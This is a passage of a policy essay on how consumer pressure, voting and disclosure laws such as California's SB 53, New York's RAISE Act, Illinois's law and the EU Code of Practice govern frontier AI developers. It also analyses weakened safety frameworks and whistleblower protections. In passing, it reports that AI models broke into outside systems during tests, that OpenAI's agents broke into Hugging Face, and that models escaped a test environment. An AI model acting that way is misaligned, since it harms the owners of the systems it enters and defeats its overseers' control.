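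It is also doubtful that frontier developers behave by copying one another. The simulations have about a hundred developers, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Bova and colleagues admit that large companies may plan ahead more and imitate less. A developer that can foresee a crackdown might behave well without first seeing a rival punished, or it might lobby to prevent the crackdown.

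The repair by discerning users needs them to know whether a regulator is any good. This looks unrealistic at first, since most of the people in Zou's survey didn't even know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations. A lazy regulator can also look effective for years if nothing happens to go wrong. But users may not need very accurate information. Suppose, as an extension of the model, that users judge each regulator correctly with probability q and that everyone acts on that judgment. With no offenders left, enforcement pays when

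funding × (2q − 1) > cost of enforcing

If funding is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, users have to be right only a little more than 56% of the time. If enforcement costs 3, they have to be right more than 87.5% of the time. Oversight can therefore last with a poorly informed public only if enforcement costs little.

Governments could make regulators easier to judge. Alalawi and colleagues suggest a register of AI models so that users know which evaluation applies to which product. They also want regulators to publish their planned tests in advance. Large companies that buy AI could use this information much better than most individuals.

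A more serious problem is the model's assumption that a regulator with a bad reputation loses funding because fewer people use AI. A government agency usually gets its budget from the legislature, and a fall in chatbot use might not affect that budget. The model fits a private auditor better, provided that the auditor's clients lose customers when the auditor has a bad reputation.

Many people also can't refuse AI. Their employer may have chosen the assistant they use at work, and Google added AI answers to a search engine people already used. The regulator keeps the funding from these captive users whether or not it enforces the rules. In the version of the model where enforcement is cheap, only a little over one user in eight has to be willing and able to leave, and their caution protects the rest. If enforcement costs 3, more than three quarters of users have to be able to leave, which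 is hard to imagine for a technology built into phones and office software.

The idea works least well when a product harms people who don't use it. Suppose an unsafe product harms only strangers. Its user gets the full 4 points whether or not it is safe, so refusing it because the regulator is lax means giving up 4 points to protect somebody else. Selfish users won't do that, so the regulator faces no pressure from them to be strict. Self-interested users might still insist on a regulator that protects them, but it could satisfy them while neglecting everyone else. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that their model covers only harm to the immediate user and that wider harms would need a substantially different one.

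*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that many of the worst dangers of advanced AI may hit its developers and users first. If so, their self-interest would guard against more of the danger than it seems to. But it still wouldn't protect a company if someone else's AI broke into its network, and one user's refusal to use AI would hardly change the odds of a catastrophe.

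*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models harm to other people using a village with two genies. One genie does whatever makes the wisher feel satisfied. The other weighs the harm first and sometimes refuses. Villagers care somewhat about their neighbours and gossip about wishes that went wrong. Under certain conditions, the careful genie replaces the other once enough villagers use it, as long as this happens before the village runs out of shared resources.

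Even then, the village isn't necessarily safe. The careful genie may have a different idea of harm from the villagers, or the worst effects may appear only after everyone has adopted it, when the village can't switch back. Lewis-Sandy concludes that users' adoption of a more careful AI is not enough in general to prevent harm to the community. This result already assumes that users give some weight to other people's losses, an assumption that the surveys of what AI users would pay for did little to support.

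The three-player game doesn't cover unreleased models. A developer is penalized only when somebody adopts its product, and the regulator gains nothing from overseeing a product that nobody has adopted. To oversee a system running inside a company, a regulator would need access to that company and funding that doesn't depend on customers.

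## How public concern becomes law, or fails to

A regulator usually needs a law to get independent funding and access to unreleased models, so people who worry about AI may achieve more as voters than as buyers. A safety law spreads its cost across every developer and, indirectly, every customer, while someone who buys a safer chatbot pays for it alone. A person could therefore sensibly vote for a rule that protects strangers without being willing to pay for the same protection individually.

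American voters are clearly concerned about AI, but it is much less clear that they vote based on that concern, or that the resulting laws are strong enough to make a difference.

### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

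Reported fear of extinction depends more on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easy to agree with, and 35 of the 73 points came from people who were only "somewhat" concerned. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll with a stricter question. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June, and 27% said AI was *likely* to drive humanity extinct.

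Quinnipiac's most useful result for legislators is probably that 86% of participants would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. The question includes a drawback, though not one that people would notice in their own budgets. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, so voters who want "safety" may have quite different laws in mind.

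These opinions predate that autumn's alarming news by months. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63% for February. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's participants said they were unsure, but they show no sign of a surge.

Concern about AI has grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If this continues, AI safety could become a partisan issue, and laws about it would then depend on which party is in power.

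### Holding a view and voting on it

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect anyone's vote. In the poll Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, or around one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but people who thought extinction likely were apparently little more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

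Polls around the November 2026 midterm elections disagree about how much AI mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the factors driving people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy, cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also relies on exit polls.

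| What pollsters measured | Result |
|---|---|
| AI as the thing that drove a person's vote (Buchanan) | 1% |
| AI as one of a person's two top issues (The Argument, May and June) | 6% |
| AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in a person's vote (NBC) | 56% |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the questions differ. A voter asked directly about AI can call it a major factor and say the same about prices, healthcare and other issues. If that voter can pick only one or two issues, choosing prices and healthcare leaves no room for AI. The NBC figure also includes data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to safety.

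Other polls suggest which issues competed with AI for voters' attention. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the leading concerns.

If 300,000 people vote in a congressional race and 1% of them choose mainly on AI, a candidate who opposes safety rules risks at most 3,000 votes, even if all the other voters tell pollsters they want such rules. That could decide a close race but not most races. Voters also had no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

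An issue can become important to voters very quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. People seem to react to what they can see happening. In the same poll, voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a priority. For catastrophic risks, waiting for a crisis could mean acting too late.

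### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's experience shows how much a safety law can change before it passes. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses of the legislature in 2024. Its main provisions would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly, and pay for an outside audit every year (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing among other things that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

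Newsom then asked a group of experts to work out better rules. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, names its leaders as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. In their final report, in June 2025, they recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but did not endorse any bill. They also warned that evidence of AI helping novices towards chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown since the group's draft in March.

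About three weeks later, Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along the group's lines, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law left out the required testing, the shutdown ability and the annual audits. It mainly kept a duty to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, along with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster.

The technology industry is partly responsible for this. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying and traded away safety and liability provisions. But the earlier veto probably also did much to weaken the bill, because a senator who had already lost one bill had strong reason to write the next one so that the governor would sign it.

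Wiener's press release says SB 53 turns voluntary promises by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties, so the law required little that these companies had not already promised.

It is hard to say how much public opinion influenced any of this. In a comment on Moses's article, Raemon wonders whether Newsom signed SB 53 because he had already proved himself a defender of innovation and could now present the law as his own idea, or because the political situation had changed. Public concern might deserve a good deal of credit under the second explanation but very little under the first.

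### Federal attempts to block state laws

State laws like SB 53 matter more because Congress has not passed a comparable one, but federal law can override them, which is called preemption. In the summer of 2025, President Trump's main budget bill contained provisions that would have prevented states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove those provisions, which suggests that even politicians friendly to the industry did not want to defend a ban on state rules with nothing to replace them.

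The Trump administration then turned to the courts. Moses notes that the Justice Department has an AI Litigation Task Force whose targets include California's laws, and expects the federal government to resist any binding safety requirement. To overturn a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or with the Constitution, for instance by burdening trade between states too heavily. The first argument is harder to make while there is no federal AI law. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive even for a state that wins, so the threat of one could discourage smaller states from passing AI laws.

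There is a reasonable case for a single national law. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, and complying with fifty different sets of rules could take staff away from safety work. This supports replacing state laws with a federal law of similar strength, but not removing them first and hoping that Congress acts later.

### Whether strict rules would serve the biggest developers

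Leading the Future, the best-known industry campaign group, argues that regulation entrenches the companies already ahead and helps China, according to Gage. The first claim is a charge of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry or its largest members shape rules for their own benefit.

Suppose a required audit costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion, but half for a start-up that brings in $10 million. The large company might welcome the audit because it keeps the start-up out of the market. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A slowdown could also preserve those developers' lead.

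Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 covers only a few well-funded developers and only their most advanced models, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing until it became a serious competitor, when it could probably afford the cost.

The history of SB 53 also fits poorly with the charge that the largest developers wanted rules only they could afford. Annual audits and compulsory testing were dropped, though developers with that aim would have wanted to keep them. The companies seem to have wanted weaker rules. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, suspects this of some industry leaders, and Mills quotes his version of their message: "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

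Leading the Future's donors also give reason to doubt the theory that strict rules mainly protect companies like OpenAI. Gage lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Brockman would be unlikely to fund a campaign against strict rules if they mainly protected companies like his.

Companies could still capture future laws. A licence that only three companies could get would deserve suspicion. But a rule can help both a large developer and the public, as minimum standards for both companies did in Laufer and colleagues' model. Legislators should give more weight to whether a rule makes harm less likely and whether a newcomer could meet it than to who asked for it.

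### Money and data centers in the midterms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing, and it supported candidates from both parties. A year earlier it might have had no rivals. By the midterms it had rivals with more to spend, at least in the most easily counted kind of spending.

Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Gage's figures, which come from campaign filings up to 6 November, super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million for or against particular candidates. The pro-industry side spent $27.9 million. Groups that favoured more safety or were hostile to the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Two of the populist groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the pro-AI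 groups struggled to turn their money into victories.

This is weaker evidence of voters' anger about AI than it seems. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls the election by some measures the Democrats' best since Watergate, so some of those 11 candidates might have lost anyway. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in certain local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The spending figures also leave out lobbying, which comes after the election and gets far less attention from voters.

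The local contests were much clearer. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on hard-line positions against data centers. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity.

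Bans on new data centers would affect AI companies far more than any boycott has. But voters, like customers, were largely protecting themselves. They complained about electricity bills, water and the local environment, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports big majorities against building data centers in voters' own communities. Bans could slow the development of more powerful AI and so leave more time for safety research, or they could just move construction to another state or country. Either way, they would not require anyone to test a model more carefully.

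### What changed in autumn 2026

In the months before the election, employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. Staff at leading developers resigned and issued public warnings, and several companies admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

Politicians began to ask for more than disclosure. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted in mid-September to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. Two days after that article appeared, Newsom issued an order that, according to Moses, told California's agencies to speed up the state's existing audit laws and to recommend, by 16 November, what to do about mandatory outside checks, auditors working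 inside companies, wider incident reporting and "kill switches". The bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier had included both outside audits and a way to shut models down.

Although California had already started on audits, the timing suggests that the warnings and incidents mattered. They probably gave politicians a reason to act on a concern people already had, rather than changing many voters' minds, since about as many Americans had thought in February that AI was moving too quickly. Warnings from people who build these systems are also harder to dismiss as science fiction.

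The order only asks for recommendations, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to decide what to do with them. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would usually apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent.

### Votes compared with purchases

The ChatGPT boycott got OpenAI to revise one contract within days. California took a year after the veto of SB 1047 to enact SB 53, but the law covers several competing developers, protects people who never bought their products, and remains in force after public attention fades. In this comparison, political pressure has achieved more than consumer pressure, especially on catastrophic risk and harm to non-customers.

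SB 53 owed a great deal to one persistent senator and a group of experts, and it passed well before the alarm of autumn 2026, so public awareness alone does not explain it. Where voters clearly forced a result, they were mostly voting about buildings near their homes. They have not yet won a rule on how safe a frontier model must be before release.

Hashim believes the midterms made strong federal legislation much more likely. The morning after the election, he thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House of Representatives. They could then pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but Trump, who has resisted slowing AI development, could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so even with those gains Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican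 senators and 29 Republican representatives. This is conceivable because most Republican voters say in polls that AI is moving too fast, but so far few of those voters seem likely to punish a representative who votes against an override.

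## Laws that make developers publish their safety practices

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws for frontier developers. These laws mostly let the companies choose their own precautions. A developer has to write down how it will prevent a catastrophe, show the document to the public or a regulator, and then follow it.

In California this approach is known as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by Newsom's expert group. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing the state's law, explains the reasoning. Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Legislators can use the results to write better rules later, which is meant to make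 it easier to avoid acting too early or too late.

Some of the people behind the Carnegie report have since joined companies that the law covers. *Trust but Verify* lists Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's group, as now working at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, as now at OpenAI. But the approach has wider support. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws and calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

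If a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, and then skips the test, California can seek a penalty. A developer that never made the promise breaks no rule by skipping the test. A developer can also drop the promise without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes its revised safety practices and gives a reason for the change.

### What California requires

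SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. State officials must review these definitions every year, because better training methods could produce strong models with less computing than the threshold.

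The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision;
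- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Bad medical advice and fake sexual images are therefore outside SB 53, as are most break-ins at a single company.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum for any of these topics, so a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside evaluation, for example, by describing very little.

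The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This seems to let a company relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule, and tell the public a few weeks later.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put this in a system card, a technical document many developers already publish with a new model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that similar disclosures in the European Union go to regulators, whereas California's are public, so customers and rating groups can use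 them too.

SB 53 also covers models that have not been released to customers. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are confidential, and the law specifies almost nothing about what they should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that they cover what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards are in place, and how the company governs its use.

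California's law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years. The law also has rules for whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said this duty did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

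### How New York, Illinois and Europe differ

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, originally differed a good deal from SB 53. An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned it with SB 53, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the remaining differences. New York exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. That geographic limit may help the state defend the law against a claim that it interferes with interstate trade.

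Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first in any state to require independent safety audits. The law firm Akerman explains this requirement by noting that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

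The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), so it covers more models. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing for British politicians, explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models and assess the risks, but does not strictly require a safety framework. The framework comes from the Code of Practice, which a company can follow to show that it complies with the Act. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office each update to their framework within five business days, with a changelog that describes how and why it changed.

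| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who receives the safety framework | The public | The public | The public, from 2028 | The AI Office, under the Code |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | Not clearly defined |
| Whistleblower rules in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes, from 2027 | No, but general EU law protects whistleblowers |

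MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the American laws as the basis for a national standard. The endorsement could mean that the laws are sensible, that they require little, or both.

### What the frameworks promised before and after

Before SB 53 took effect, the frameworks were weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more just by copying others. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would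 accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Zhu tracked individual commitments through 12 framework revisions by seven developers and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The table lists the larger revisions by the best-known companies, grouped by whether they came before or after SB 53 took effect.

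| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2026** | | | |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| **From 2026** | | | |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
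| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The 75% figure slightly overstates the weakening because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If these also count as changes, weakenings made up 57% of changes before 2026 and 41% afterwards, calculated from Zhu's figures for all 12 revisions. Much of this apparent improvement comes from Meta's 57 additions, and without Meta the later figure is 52%. A simple count also gives a trivial new promise the same weight as the removal of an important one.

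The timing makes it even harder to credit the law. SB 53 passed in September 2025, so a company could have revised its framework early to prepare. In December 2025, xAI made a small revision that weakened one commitment, strengthened three and added five. Six months later, when the law was in force, xAI made another revision that weakened far more commitments than it strengthened.

Zhu mainly examines whether readers can tell what has changed. Developers published some explanation for eight of the revisions, but readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from these explanations, and 30% were not mentioned even in general terms. Readers could not fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind had tied one danger level to AI substantially speeding up research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The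 new version mentions only "historical rates", though Google DeepMind described the definitions as sharper when it announced the change.

SB 53's duty to justify changes has not visibly helped. Readers could not fully identify 60% of changes before 2026 and 67% afterwards. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions, including its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. If that revision was a "material modification", xAI should have published a justification, but the law does not define the term.

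These percentages are approximate. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and no other person independently checked it. Two other Claude models recoded a sample and got similar overall rates, but they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an explanation fully or only partly identified a change. Zhu stresses that a missing explanation does not prove a company meant to hide anything.

### Whether a promise has changed a model

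A published commitment can affect a release. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and extra safeguards against weapons misuse, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger level set in its published safety framework. But Anthropic made that commitment voluntarily, before SB 53 passed.

It is hard to identify a release that a disclosure law has delayed or changed. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released models late in Europe or not at all. The delays might have other causes, such as privacy law. They would also do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because someone outside Europe could still use the model to attack a European target.

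Developers have changed their promises in other cases too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy loosened commitments that the company had previously been willing to keep regardless of what its rivals did. According to Zhu, OpenAI's earlier promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" is now only an optional clause on outside evaluation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it.

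Some of these changes may have been reasonable. A company that learns that a test is useless should drop it, and one that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. SB 53 requires companies to give a reason for such changes but doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

OpenAI faces a different accusation, that it did not follow its own published safety framework. Its Frontier Governance Framework, released in May 2026, says that OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing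 any tiers.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework. It calls that framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. That omission is awkward because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires the company's report at each release to summarise the assessments made under its framework.

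After testing under the older framework, OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. Less than a year earlier, Stelling and colleagues had found that OpenAI's framework described its security measures in detail for models rated "high" but not for those rated "critical".

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke its promise despite the law. But the law gave outsiders a specific promise to check and a legal argument to use when they found it broken. Before 2026, they could have done little more than accuse the company of hypocrisy.

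### What developers would have done anyway

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of American and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The duty to publish a safety framework therefore probably changed little at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had them.

The law's influence is easier to see in the companies' new documents, which probably would not exist in their present form without such laws. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and Zhu notes that its promise to justify changes within 30 days follows the law almost word for word. OpenAI wrote its new framework to fit the state laws, and it covers loss of control, which the older one apparently does not.

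These are still only changes to documents. Having two frameworks might even help a company avoid its promises, if it puts the minimum in the one the law requires and its more ambitious commitments in the other. But promises could also become easier to enforce if they move into the legally required framework, as Anthropic's commitments on security audits did. However, Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of that framework, so readers cannot check its list of changes against the earlier text.

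The duty to report on internal use may matter more, because it gives the state information that companies had little reason to volunteer. Since the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether companies are candid in them or whether anyone in the government acts on them.

SB 53 is probably most useful for preventing a developer that falls behind its competitors from dropping its safety framework. This effect would be almost invisible until a company wanted to do so, and the law does more to keep a framework in place than to stop the company from weakening it.

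### Letting developers set their own standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A developer could satisfy SB 53 with a poor plan, as long as it followed the plan. Miller and colleagues similarly object that companies write their own protocols and run their own tests.

Supporters can fairly reply that legislators don't know enough to write a better plan, and that a detailed test written into law might be obsolete within a year. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against a general duty to take reasonable care, which courts apply to many technologies that legislators don't understand. Under such a duty, developers would choose their own methods, but a court could still decide that those methods were not good enough.

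Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough." The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers fits this account of enforcement, since a nonprofit, the Midas Project, raised it and the press spread it. The Midas Project could spot the problem because anyone could see that the tiers were missing. It would have had a much harder time discovering that a company had broken a promise about its internal security. The Carnegie report also says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating developers.

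Compulsory disclosure may also encourage vagueness. A company that promises a test every three months can be penalized for missing one, so it is less likely to be penalized if it promises only to test "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most frameworks, often for important decisions such as pausing development. For example, xAI's framework said that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which doesn't commit it to doing so.

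SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, but so far there is little evidence that it has led them to do so. Companies wrote those vague phrases before the law took effect. By Zhu's count, 78% of material changes to existing commitments before 2026 weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. OpenAI's new framework was specific enough to get the company into trouble, and other companies may learn from this to promise less.

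Zhu proposes making developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would take little effort. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written explanations left two of them unclear. With a list, critics and customers would notice sooner if a company weakened its framework, though the list would not prevent it from doing so.

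### Who can report a broken promise

SB 53 relies heavily on employees because they can see things that the public can't. The law prohibits a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but does not have to be right.

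Employees who are covered have quite strong protection. An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

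Few employees have whistleblower protection under California's AI law. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models, or a salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing one, may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Employees can safely report to recipients that include the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not journalists. These provisions also do not protect someone who resigns and warns the public.

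Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 explicitly preserves their right to report violations under it. That law protects an engineer who reports that the company has broken its own framework, which is a violation, but it may not protect one who reports a serious danger that the framework never mentions. A vague framework therefore also limits what ordinary employees can safely report, because it contains fewer commitments that the company could break.

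## Incident reports, investigations and fines

An employee's warning costs a developer nothing unless somebody with power acts on it. To deter a company that would rather break a rule, an authority has to learn of the breach, prove it, and impose a penalty larger than the company's gain. If the company cares only about money, it will comply when

chance of discovery × chance of proof × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

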